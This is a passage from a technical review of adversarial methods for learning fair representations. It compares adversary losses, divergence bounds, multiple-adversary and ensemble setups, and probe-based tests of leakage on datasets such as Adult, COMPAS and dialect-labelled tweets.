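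L1 has one advantage over cross-entropy even when the groups are balanced. For a single sigmoid unit, the L1 score is the same difference in average outputs that Kim and colleagues use, so it can distinguish a group split between −1 and +1 from a group at 0. Cross-entropy misses this difference with the same unit. L1 may therefore detect more when the adversary is very small, provided that training finds the threshold.

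### What balanced cross-entropy measures

Balanced cross-entropy does not measure total variation distance, but it measures something that limits it. Write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the two groups' distributions of $Z$ and $M = \tfrac12(P_0 + P_1)$ for their average. Putting the best output $h^*$ into the balanced loss gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_0[\ln(1-h^*)] - \mathbb{E}_1[\ln h^*] = 2\ln 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P_0,P_1),$$

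where the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_0,P_1) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,M).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(P/M)$ under $P$. The JSD is zero when the groups' distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ when they do not overlap. An encoder that raises the best adversary's balanced loss therefore lowers the JSD.

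A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a cap. It implies that $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ is at least twice the square of the total variation distance between $P$ and $M$. Since $M$ lies halfway between the groups, its distance from each is half of $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$. Both KL terms are then at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$, and so is their average, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P_0,P_1)}.$$

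In the toy table the JSD is 0.115 nats, so the bound is 0.479, somewhat above the true 0.368. For equalized odds, the owner computes the JSD separately for each label and adds the two square roots:

$$\Delta_{\text{sum}} \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JSD}_0} + \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JSD}_1}.$$

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) list the JSD and total variation as f-divergences and quote a lemma that processing $Z$ cannot increase any f-divergence. A classifier's predictions are therefore at least as similar across the groups as the representation is.

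This derivation fills a gap in Zhao and colleagues' justification for balanced cross-entropy. They note that this loss is an upper bound on the balanced error rate, which they want to optimize, because $1-h \le -\ln h$. That works for the adversary, since lowering an upper bound on its error limits the error. But the encoder tries to raise the adversary's error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error goes up. The JSD bound provides that guarantee when the adversary is optimal.

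Because the bound depends on the square root of the JSD, even a small JSD allows a sizable gap. To cap the equalized odds gap at 0.10, with 0.05 for each label, the JSD must be at most 0.00125 nats. The adversary's average loss would then have to be at least 0.692, when pure chance gives 0.693. There could therefore be a gap of that size even when the loss curve looks as if the adversary has learned nothing.

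When the groups differ in size and no balancing is applied, the chance level falls below the usual 0.693 nats. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that predict whether students will answer their next question correctly, using an adversary that receives the models' hidden features through a gradient reversal layer. For one attribute, the paper gives the chance level as 0.536 nats, which corresponds to a smaller group of about 23%. Anyone who compared the adversary's loss with 0.693 would wrongly conclude that the adversary had found a lot. At an adversarial weight of 1, the final loss was within 0.005 nats of chance, which the paper takes to mean that the adversary could recover little about the group. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the groups' shares and $I$ is the best adversary's improvement on chance, the same argument as above gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{I/(2\pi_0\pi_1)}$. An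 improvement of 0.005 nats would still allow a total variation distance of about 0.12, or more if the adversary was not the best possible.

Other divergences can replace the JSD. In *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, Zhong and Tandon (2023) use a second network to estimate whichever f-divergence the user chooses, including total variation. Their method compares classifier outputs instead of representations, so it protects only that classifier. They define equalized odds over both labels, but their training algorithm compares only people with $Y=1$, so it targets equal opportunity.

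### LAFTR's trade-off curves on Adult

The main experimental evidence for L1 comes from LAFTR's results on the Adult dataset. Madras and colleagues plotted accuracy against the fairness gap for their L1 objectives for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, keeping only the points that no other point beat on both measures. They added a fourth curve to the demographic parity plot for Edwards and Storkey's cross-entropy objective. L1 was more accurate than cross-entropy at small gaps in that plot.

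This is limited evidence for L1. The comparison covers only demographic parity, so it does not show which loss gives a smaller equalized odds gap. It also omits balanced cross-entropy, and because the dataset has twice as many men as women, the balancing could explain the result. Each point is a median over classifiers trained on the same saved encoder, so the curves do not show how much the result would change if the encoder were retrained.

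The paper is also inconsistent about the loss used for the classifier trained alongside the encoder. The main text states that all experiments used cross-entropy because other losses made training unstable, but the appendix states that both the classifier and the adversary were trained with absolute error. Zhao and colleagues describe LAFTR as using cross-entropy for the classifier, as the main text does. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment because the two losses have gradients of different sizes, so the same adversarial weight would lead to a different balance between accuracy and fairness.

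Zhao and colleagues' comparison of LAFTR with their method, CFAIR-EO, favours cross-entropy, but it does not isolate the loss either. CFAIR-EO has two adversaries where LAFTR has one, as *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) notes. A direct test would train the same networks with balanced cross-entropy and with group-normalized L1 and measure the equalized odds gap for each, but none of the comparisons here does that.

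### Balancing the adversary's data

Training the adversary on equal numbers from each group also balances the groups, and on average has the same effect as weighting the loss. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, tested this on the Adult dataset with an ordinary log loss. Their classifier and adversary shared one hidden layer of 128 units but had separate streams of training data. The adversary's data either kept the population's ratio of men to women or contained equal numbers of each. They ran every setting ten times and set the classifier's cut-off so that the overall share of positive predictions matched the share of positives in the training data.

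With no adversary, accuracy was 82.3%. The false positive rates differed by 0.108 and the false negative rates by 0.059, for an equalized odds gap of 0.167. Balanced data reduced the gaps much more than unbalanced data did and made results more consistent between runs, but it also lowered accuracy more. This is the best direct evidence that balance matters, though it does not show that balance gives a better trade-off, since a larger adversarial weight could also have lowered both the gaps and the accuracy.

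They also varied the labels in the adversary's data, and the results matched the definitions of fairness. Training the adversary only on high earners did most to equalize false negative rates, and training it only on low earners did most to equalize false positive rates. Using equal numbers of both improved every measure.

Beutel and colleagues associate training the adversary on a mix of both labels with demographic parity, but this is not quite right if all four combinations of group and label are equally common in the adversary's data. Income then no longer predicts sex, so the adversary does not penalize a representation that reveals only income. A classifier using that representation would meet equalized odds but not demographic parity. However, a representation can avoid the penalty and still violate equalized odds. An adversary that does not receive the label would not detect a representation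 that equals the outcome in one group and its opposite in the other.

In most cases, training the adversary on data from only 500 people, about 1.5% of the training set, was enough to have a significant effect on the fairness measures. This helps anyone who knows the sensitive attribute for only a few people.

### Making the adversary uncertain

In the methods above, the encoder is trained to make the adversary wrong. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) instead trains it to make the adversary uncertain. The adversary still minimizes cross-entropy, but the encoder maximizes the entropy of the adversary's predictions, which for two groups is highest when each is predicted with probability 50%. The adversary's loss has no such maximum, so an encoder trained to increase it can keep doing so by making the adversary more confidently wrong. Computing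 the entropy doesn't require the true group, so the encoder can also be trained on people whose group is unknown.

With the best possible adversary, the two objectives are the same, because the adversary's expected loss and the expected entropy of its predictions both equal the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $Z$ is known. Any difference must therefore come from training with an imperfect adversary. In a small linear game, Roy and Boddeti found that training with the usual objective circled the solution, while training with the entropy objective converged to it. With a slightly different adversary, both converged.

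They also claim to prove that the best encoder leads the adversary to predict every group with equal probability. This can be true only when the groups are the same size, because the best adversary's average prediction for each group must match that group's true share. On Adult, its average predicted probability of "man" would have to be about 0.67.

Roy and Boddeti's experiment on Adult does not show which objective is better. A new adversary predicted sex with 67.7% accuracy from the finished representation trained with the usual objective, and with 65.5% accuracy from the one trained with the entropy objective. The second score is below the roughly 67% accuracy of always guessing "man", so it does not necessarily mean that less information about sex remained. They did not report balanced accuracy or the equalized odds gap.

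A more recent comparison has the same problem. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) introduced focal entropy, which gives extra weight to confusion between similar classes. The paper lists adversary accuracies on Adult of 0.68 for the usual objective, 0.65 for ordinary entropy and 0.62 for focal entropy. But the first two figures come from earlier papers, and on Adult both sexes were treated as "similar", which turns focal entropy back into ordinary entropy. The drop from 0.65 to 0.62 must then come from other differences, such as the network. The paper does include a proper comparison on CIFAR-100, an image dataset, with the 100 classes as the sensitive attribute. Focal entropy raised accuracy on the main task from 70% to 82% at the same adversary accuracy, but with only two groups it has no similar classes to focus on.

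### Wasserstein critics

The last alternative is a Wasserstein adversary, usually called a critic. It assigns each $z$ a real number instead of predicting the group, and is trained to make the groups' average numbers differ as much as possible. Like group-normalized L1, it maximizes a difference in averages, so unequal group sizes do not bias it. L1 restricts the adversary's outputs to between 0 and 1, so the largest difference it can reach is the total variation distance. The critic's outputs are unbounded, but they may not change faster than $z$ does. Its largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one group's points would have to move to match the other group's distribution. The critic has no sigmoid, so its gradients do not fade when its outputs are extreme.

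Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, trained such a critic almost to convergence before each encoder update and limited its slope by clipping its weights to a fixed range. They proved that the difference between the groups' average scores is at most $K$ times the Wasserstein distance, where $K$ is the steepest slope of the user's classifier. This bounds the demographic parity gap in scores, but not the equalized odds gap. Like Park and colleagues' theorem, it also does not apply to a yes-or-no cut-off, which has no finite slope. The distance also depends on the scale of $z$. An encoder could reduce it tenfold by shrinking every $z$ to a tenth of its size, without removing any information. Their objective does not prevent this, because the decoder can reverse the shrinking.

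In their experiments the critic was linear, so it could detect only differences in the groups' average $z$. On Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute, the highest average score of any racial group was 1.70 times the lowest with the original data and 1.01 times the lowest with the learned representation. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.64 to 0.42.

Two papers continue this approach. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) applies a Wasserstein critic to text, including a version for equalized odds, and treats the clipping range as a setting to tune. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) replaces clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient and gives a similar bound for classifiers with a limited slope. It presents this only as a supplementary special case.

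## Do two or more adversaries reduce the gap more than one, and at what cost in accuracy?

An adversary for equalized odds has to detect group differences both among people with a negative outcome and among people with a positive one. Zhao and colleagues used a separate adversary for each outcome, and on the Adult dataset their method reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR, which uses a single adversary. They credit part of the improvement to the second adversary, which may be right, but they changed too many things at once to show it. Other researchers have trained several adversaries on the same task, with mixed results.

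### Five methods on one network

Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of training the same small network.

| Method | Loss for predicting $Y$ | Adversaries | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NODEBIAS | Cross-entropy | None | None |
| FAIR | Cross-entropy | One for everybody | Cross-entropy |
| LAFTR | Cross-entropy | One for everybody | L1, averaged within each group and label |
| CFAIR-EO | Cross-entropy | Two, one per label | Balanced cross-entropy |
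| CFAIR | Balanced cross-entropy | Two, one per label | Balanced cross-entropy |

FAIR is Edwards and Storkey's method and aims at demographic parity. CFAIR, short for conditional fair representations, is the new method. Its objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{h_0,h_1}\ \mathrm{BER}(g) - \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{BER}_0(h_0) + \mathrm{BER}_1(h_1)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{BER}(g)$ is the classifier's balanced error rate for the outcome and $\mathrm{BER}_y(h_y)$ is an adversary's balanced error rate for the group among people with label $y$. Minimizing these rates directly is computationally intractable, so in practice balanced cross-entropy replaces them. CFAIR-EO is a variant that balances only the adversaries' losses.

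On Adult, the encoder turned 114 attributes into 60 numbers, and each adversary had one hidden layer of 50 units. The adversarial weight $\lambda$ was 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. On COMPAS, the encoder and each adversary had 10 hidden units, and the weight was 0.1, 1 or 10. All the adversarial methods used gradient reversal, so each adversary took only one step per encoder step. With minibatches of 512, each adversary took about 5,900 steps over 100 epochs on Adult. On COMPAS, training lasted at most 20 epochs, or about 180 steps, which gave the adversaries little time to learn.

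The team measured the max form of the equalized odds gap, the demographic parity gap, the error gap (the difference between the groups' overall error rates) and the joint error (the sum of those two rates).

On Adult, CFAIR, CFAIR-EO and LAFTR all reached a small equalized odds gap, and CFAIR-EO's was smaller than LAFTR's. All three also reduced the demographic parity gap, though FAIR reduced it most. The error gap stayed at around 0.12 for every method except CFAIR. At a weight of 1,000, CFAIR's error gap fell almost to zero, but its joint error rose considerably.

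On COMPAS, every method lost accuracy as the weight increased, but CFAIR lost the least. It also reduced the error gap, the equalized odds gap and the demographic parity gap. CFAIR-EO was slightly worse than CFAIR on both fairness and joint error. The paper's discussion of COMPAS does not compare CFAIR-EO with LAFTR, so the evidence for two adversaries comes only from Adult.

### Both methods pursue the same target

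LAFTR's score and CFAIR's balanced error rates look different, but for adversaries that guess 0 or 1 they are the same quantity. For one label, the adversary's success rate in each group is one minus its error rate there. The two success rates therefore add up to $s_y = 2 - \mathrm{BER}_y$, and the score from Madras and colleagues' theorem becomes

$$L(h) = s_0 + s_1 - 2 = 2 - (\mathrm{BER}_0 + \mathrm{BER}_1).$$

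The four error rates for the adversary built from the COMPAS score add up to 1.589. Subtracting this from 2 gives 0.411, the same score as before.

LAFTR's encoder is trained to lower $\gamma L(h)$, while CFAIR's is trained to lower $-\lambda(\mathrm{BER}_0 + \mathrm{BER}_1)$. If $\gamma = \lambda$, the two terms differ only by the constant $2\gamma$, which does not affect training.

The identity extends to outputs between 0 and 1 if we read each output as the probability of guessing group 1. The average absolute error is then the expected error rate, so LAFTR's L1 loss measures the balanced error rate directly, while balanced cross-entropy is only an upper bound on it. LAFTR therefore follows Zhao and colleagues' stated objective for the adversaries more closely than CFAIR-EO does.

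A second adversary does not raise the best possible score, because the best single adversary that receives the label already uses a separate rule for each label. If two adversaries do better in practice, the reason must be their capacity or their training.

### What else differed between LAFTR and CFAIR-EO

One possible explanation is that the second adversary helped only by adding hidden units, which an owner could add to a single adversary just as easily. Each adversary on Adult had 3,101 parameters, so CFAIR-EO's two had 6,202 in total, twice as many as LAFTR's one if it received only $Z$. A single network that receives the label can compute the same outputs as the pair if it has about twice as many hidden units, because large weights on the label can switch off half of the units when $Y=0$ and the other half when $Y=1$. With only 50 units, it has to share them between the two labels.

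The adversary's loss changed too, and Zhao and colleagues name cross-entropy's statistical efficiency as the second reason for CFAIR-EO's advantage. Comparing the methods at the same weight is also a problem, because equal weights do not put equal pressure on the encoder. Suppose that, for one label, $Z = 1$ has probability $0.5 - \delta/2$ in group 0 and $0.5 + \delta/2$ in group 1, so that the total variation distance is $\delta$. Before weighting, the best L1 adversary adds $\delta$ to the encoder's penalty, while the best adversary under balanced cross-entropy adds twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is about $\delta^2$. A small reduction in $\delta$ therefore lowers the L1 penalty about five times as much as the cross-entropy penalty when $\delta$ is 0.1, and about fifty times as much when $\delta$ is 0.01.

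Real adversaries can reverse this. When two adversaries have the same weights and both predict a probability of 0.5, the L1 gradient is half the size of the cross-entropy gradient, and an L1 adversary is slow to correct confident errors. So it's unclear which method put more pressure on the encoder at any given $\lambda$. LAFTR might have matched CFAIR-EO's gap at a different $\lambda$, with the same accuracy.

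It is also unclear whether LAFTR's adversary received the label. In Madras and colleagues' version for equalized odds it does, but Zhao and colleagues' appendix gives the adversary's input as only the 60 hidden units and its output as the probability of the group given $Z$. The appendix is not reliable on this point, since it also gives the COMPAS adversary 60 inputs from an encoder with 10 hidden units, so confirming the input would require the code that produced the results.

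If the label was missing, the comparison was partly between adversaries with and without it. The effect on the Adult results would probably have been limited. LAFTR's loss still gives the four combinations of group and label equal weight, so even without the label its adversary would not penalize a representation that reveals only the outcome. It would miss differences between the groups that run in opposite directions for the two labels. But in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's results on Adult, the classifier trained without an adversary predicted a high income more often for men than for women among both low and high earners, and an adversary can detect that kind of difference without the label.

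The paper shows its results only in plots and does not give the number of runs. It also does not describe training a new classifier on the frozen representation, so the gaps seem to be those of the classifier trained with the representation.

A fairly small experiment could separate these causes. It would train each of the four adversaries below with balanced cross-entropy and again with group-normalized L1, for a total of eight configurations.

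| Adversary on Adult | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the label as an input | 50 | 3,151 |
| Two, one per label | 25 each | 3,102 |
| One, with the label as an input | 100 | 6,301 |
| Two, one per label | 50 each | 6,202 |

If two networks of 25 units each did better than one of 50, separating the labels would itself be helping. If those two configurations tied but two networks of 50 units each did better, the added capacity would explain the improvement. Each configuration would need several random starts and its own range of weights, and the encoders compared should lead to equally accurate classifiers.

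The closest existing evidence comes from the text classifiers that Han, Baldwin and Cohn tested in 2022. Separate adversaries for each class did about as well as an adversary with projectors. The adversary with projectors did better than one that had the label appended to its input. This supports some separation by label, but the differences were small and results varied a lot between runs.

### Several adversaries with the same task

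An ensemble gives several adversaries the same task, in the hope that imperfectly trained adversaries will miss different things. If they were all trained perfectly, they would find the same best rule and the extra adversaries would be pointless. An ensemble could also do harm, because the usual objective averages the adversaries' losses. If one adversary out of three finds a difference that the others miss, its gradient reaches the encoder with only a third of the adversarial weight.

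Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn much the same thing, according to Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*. To make them differ, the team added a penalty to the adversaries' training:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \ne j} \big\| H_i^\top H_j \big\|_F^2.$$

$H_i$ contains the outputs of adversary $i$'s last hidden layer, with one row per example in the minibatch. Each entry of $H_i^\top H_j$ is the product of one unit's output in adversary $i$ and one unit's output in adversary $j$, summed over the examples. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these entries, so it is large when units in different adversaries respond to the same examples. It also shrinks when all the outputs shrink towards zero, so if $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ is too large, the adversaries underfit and the gap grows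 again.

The experiment used tweets labelled by sentiment and race, with the same skewed training data as the team's later Moji experiment. A frozen language model turned each tweet into 2,304 numbers, which then passed through two trainable layers of 300 units. The adversaries received the second layer's output but not the sentiment label. The table gives averages over ten runs. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the published differences in true positive and true negative rates, and the last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe predicting race from the hidden layer.

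| Training | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Probe accuracy for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 71.6% | 0.802 | 85.6% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 0.416 | 84.3% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 0.438 | 85.3% |
| Three adversaries with the difference penalty | 74.5% | 0.332 | 84.5% |
| Iterative null-space projection | 68.5% | 0.658 | 66.6% |

Three ordinary adversaries did no better than one. Adding the difference penalty made the gap about a fifth smaller than with a single adversary. Both parts of the gap fell by roughly three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The results also varied less from run to run. Tuning may account for some of the improvement, because the team searched a wide range of values for $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ but chose the adversarial weight once, for the single adversary, and used it for all the methods.

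Han and colleagues also trained ensembles of five and eight adversaries and found no substantial improvement over three. The difference penalty is summed over ordered pairs of adversaries, so it has 6 terms with three adversaries and 56 with eight. A larger ensemble therefore needs a smaller $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$, or training puts too much weight on making the adversaries differ and too little on predicting race.

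The adversaries halved the equalized odds gap, but a linear probe could still identify race almost as well as before (last column of the table), which is a risk for anyone who wants to release the representation. Iterative null-space projection repeatedly trains a linear classifier for race on frozen features and removes the directions that the classifier uses. It hid race far better than any of the adversaries but left a gap of 0.658. Han and colleagues attribute the race information that remained after adversarial training partly to the frozen language model. The adversaries' learning rate was a tenth of the main model's, so they may also have learned too slowly to keep up with the encoder, though the paper does not test this.

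The number of adversaries mattered much less here than the balance between accuracy and fairness. Han and colleagues chose the settings with the best accuracy. In their 2022 paper, they instead chose the fairest model that lost at most 5% of accuracy. Under that rule, a single adversary without the label reached a gap of 0.10 to 0.14 on the same task, with an accuracy of 68.1%.

*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) gives more encouraging evidence for plain ensembles. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another. Models often learn to guess the answer from the hypothesis alone, and the adversaries are trained to do the same from its representation. On average, new classifiers recovered less of this bias from representations trained against five adversaries than from those trained against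 one, and the difference was statistically significant in some settings. The paper suggests that nonlinear adversaries may need even larger ensembles. Because this bias is a flaw in the dataset unrelated to groups of people, the results do not show how an ensemble would affect the equalized odds gap.

### The price of demographic parity

In Han and colleagues' experiment, the adversaries raised accuracy by about three percentage points. This happened because the test set had equal numbers of examples for each of the four combinations of race and sentiment, so a classifier that had learned to rely on dialect did badly on it. When the groups' base rates also differ in the test data, hiding group membership can force a classifier to make errors.

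Zhao and Gordon proved a lower limit on these errors for demographic parity. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to a share $r$ of each group, while the true shares are $p_0$ and $p_1$. In group $a$ it must be wrong about at least $|p_a - r|$ of the people, since otherwise the totals could not differ by that much. Adding the two groups gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ \ge\ |p_0 - r| + |p_1 - r| \ \ge\ |p_0 - p_1|.$$

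If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, the two groups' error rates under any classifier trained on it sum to at least the difference in base rates, $|p_0 - p_1|$. On Adult, this difference is 0.196, so at least one sex has an error rate of 9.8% or more. If the distributions are a total variation distance $d$ apart, the lower bound on the sum falls to $|p_0 - p_1| - d$.

The limit gives both groups equal weight regardless of their size, so the loss in overall accuracy may be smaller. If the classifier predicted a high income for 31% of men and 31% of women, all the forced errors could fall on women. Women are a third of the population, so this would add only about 6.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, but about a fifth of all women would receive a false positive.

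Zhao and Gordon trained a network on Adult with an adversary that saw the last hidden layer but not the label.

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Joint error | Error gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

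The results are consistent with their theory, as they say, but the limit alone does not explain the increase in errors. Without an adversary, the joint error was already 0.275, well above the limit of 0.196, so the limit does not prove that demographic parity had to reduce accuracy here. It also does not show that demographic parity was possible without losing accuracy, because the lowest joint error a classifier can reach may be well above the limit.

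A weight of 5 removed more than four fifths of the demographic parity gap and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.004 more. Always predicting a low income is wrong about 24.6% of the time, so at a weight of 50 the network had lost half of its advantage over that constant guess. An owner who tried only the largest weight would greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by reducing the gap.

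### Aligning the groups within each label

Equalized odds avoids the limit because it allows the representation to reveal the outcome. Suppose that $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. Any classifier trained on $Z$ then has one false positive rate and one true positive rate (TPR) that apply to both groups. Its rate of positive predictions in group $a$ is $p_a\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, so its demographic parity gap is

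$$|p_0 - p_1| \cdot |\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}|.$$

Zhao and colleagues prove that when the groups are aligned within each label, the demographic parity gap is never larger than the difference in base rates, which is the gap a perfect classifier would have. The formula also fits Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's result on Adult. Their adversary brought the false positive rates to about 0.07 and the true positive rates to about 0.56. The formula predicts a demographic parity gap of 0.097 from these rates, and the measured gap was 0.100.

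With this formula, the lower limit on the joint error is $|p_0 - p_1|\,(1 - |\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}|)$, which shrinks to zero as the classifier approaches perfection. The limit is exactly zero only if the classifier gets every prediction right or every prediction wrong, though Zhao and colleagues write that it equals zero. A representation that contains only the true outcome is aligned within each label and allows perfect prediction.

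In practice, equalized odds can still reduce accuracy. A record never completely determines the outcome, and it may predict income better for one sex than the other. Equal error rates then require worse predictions for the group that is easier to predict, unless the encoder can find better information about the other group. Zhao and colleagues' result removes one obstacle to accuracy but doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

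### Why CFAIR did badly on Adult and well on COMPAS

CFAIR differs from CFAIR-EO only in the classifier's loss, which gives errors among people with positive and negative outcomes equal weight. Zhao and colleagues justify this with a theorem that, when the groups are aligned within each label, the joint error is at most twice the classifier's balanced error rate. The exact relation, which appears as a step in their proof, is more informative:

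$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 = (p_0 + p_1)\,\mathrm{FNR} + (2 - p_0 - p_1)\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

With COMPAS's base rates of 0.400 and 0.529, the coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.929 for the false negative rate and 1.071 for the false positive rate, so lowering the balanced error rate comes close to lowering the joint error. On Adult the coefficients are 0.423 and 1.577. An increase in the false positive rate there adds 3.7 times as much to the joint error as the same increase in the false negative rate, but the balanced loss weights the two equally.

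Two made-up classifiers, both of which meet equalized odds, illustrate the effect:

| | More cautious | More balanced |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| False negative rate | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Balanced error rate | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Joint error with Adult's base rates | 0.292 | 0.387 |
| Joint error with COMPAS's base rates | 0.474 | 0.372 |
| Error gap with Adult's base rates | 0.071 | 0.006 |

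A balanced loss favours the second classifier on both datasets. This lowers the joint error on COMPAS but raises it on Adult, which matches the results.

The last row explains why only CFAIR closed the error gap on Adult. When a classifier meets equalized odds, its error gap is $|p_0 - p_1| \cdot |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}|$. A group with more positive outcomes has more opportunities for false negatives, so the groups' overall error rates differ unless the false positive and false negative rates are equal. An ordinary loss on Adult produces a much higher false negative rate than false positive rate, while a balanced loss brings the two closer together. In the extreme case, a classifier that predicts a low income for everybody has no equalized odds gap, but it is wrong about 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women.

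For classifiers that do not meet equalized odds exactly, Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$|\mathrm{Err}_0 - \mathrm{Err}_1| \ \le\ |p_0 - p_1| \cdot \mathrm{BER} + 2\Delta_{\max}.$$

A small equalized odds gap and a small balanced error rate therefore guarantee a small error gap, but the error gap can also be small when the equalized odds gap is large. In ProPublica's data, the COMPAS score had an error gap of only 0.032 because the differences between groups in false positives and false negatives ran in opposite directions and almost cancelled out. The inequality's upper bound on that error gap is about 0.51.

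An owner who wants only equalized odds on data like Adult therefore has little reason to accept CFAIR's lower accuracy, since CFAIR-EO uses the same adversaries but trains the classifier with the ordinary loss. The choice matters less if the owner releases the representation, because users will train their own classifiers on it and can choose the loss and the cut-off.

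## Does the representation stay fair when a stronger classifier is trained on it?

The survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that hostile users may recover the sensitive attribute from a representation if their models are more powerful than the ones the owner used to hide it. The usual check is to train a probe on the finished representation. Several teams have done this, and even probes no larger than the training adversary, and in one case much smaller, recovered the attribute. Few of these teams also measured the equalized odds gap, which is not always larger when the attribute is easier to recover.

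### A probe with the same design as the adversary

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained classifiers to predict either a tweet's sentiment, with emojis as labels, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The sensitive attribute was the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and its final state of 300 numbers was the representation. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units, was connected to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer and did not receive the task label. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets.

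The data contained equal numbers of each combination of label and group, so chance was 50%.

| Task and attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

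During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50% in every case. For sentiment and race it was 49.0% after 50 epochs, but the new probe reached 56.0%. Adversarial training did remove some information, cutting the probe's margin over chance by 59% for sentiment and race but by only 16% for gender.

A probe accuracy of 56% allows a sizable equalized odds gap. Because the four combinations of label and group are equally common here, a user who used the probe's guess of race as a prediction of sentiment would have a gap of at least $2(2 \times 0.56 - 1) = 0.24$. The same calculation for the training adversary, with its guesses reversed to turn 49% accuracy into 51%, gives 0.04. An owner who relied on the adversary's accuracy would have underestimated the minimum gap by a factor of six. On the mention task, using the probe's guess of race as the prediction would give a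 gap of at least 0.52.

The probe probably did better because it trained on a fixed representation, while the adversary trained on one that kept changing. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had hidden the attribute only in the tweets it was trained on. Probes trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the rest were between 58.1% and 64.3% accurate. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the probe for sentiment and race reached 59.7%.

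Rare words may explain part of the leak. Elazar and Goldberg found that words were significantly rarer in tweets for which nearly all of ten probes predicted race correctly than in tweets on which the probes were evenly split. A rare word that is typical of one group appears in few minibatches, so the encoder gets few chances to learn to hide it. But most of the leak came from the LSTM. When they combined the word vectors of a well-protected encoder with the LSTM of an unprotected one, the probe's accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 59.3% for the opposite combination.

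The results for the mention task need more caution. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Elazar, found that the probe did poorly on new tweets from the same source and on text from other domains, and concluded that it had learned correlations specific to one sample. One possible cause is that the gender and age data came from only 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same person's tweets were in both the training and the test data, a probe could beat chance by recognizing individuals. Elazar and Goldberg tested fresh tweets only for sentiment and race, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

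### Larger adversaries, higher weights and ensembles

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary while keeping the probe at 300 units. The table lists the probe's accuracy for some of their settings.

| Training adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (300 units, weight 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
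| 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| Weight 0.5 | 56.8% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Weight 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Weight 5 | Training failed | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Three adversaries | 56.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

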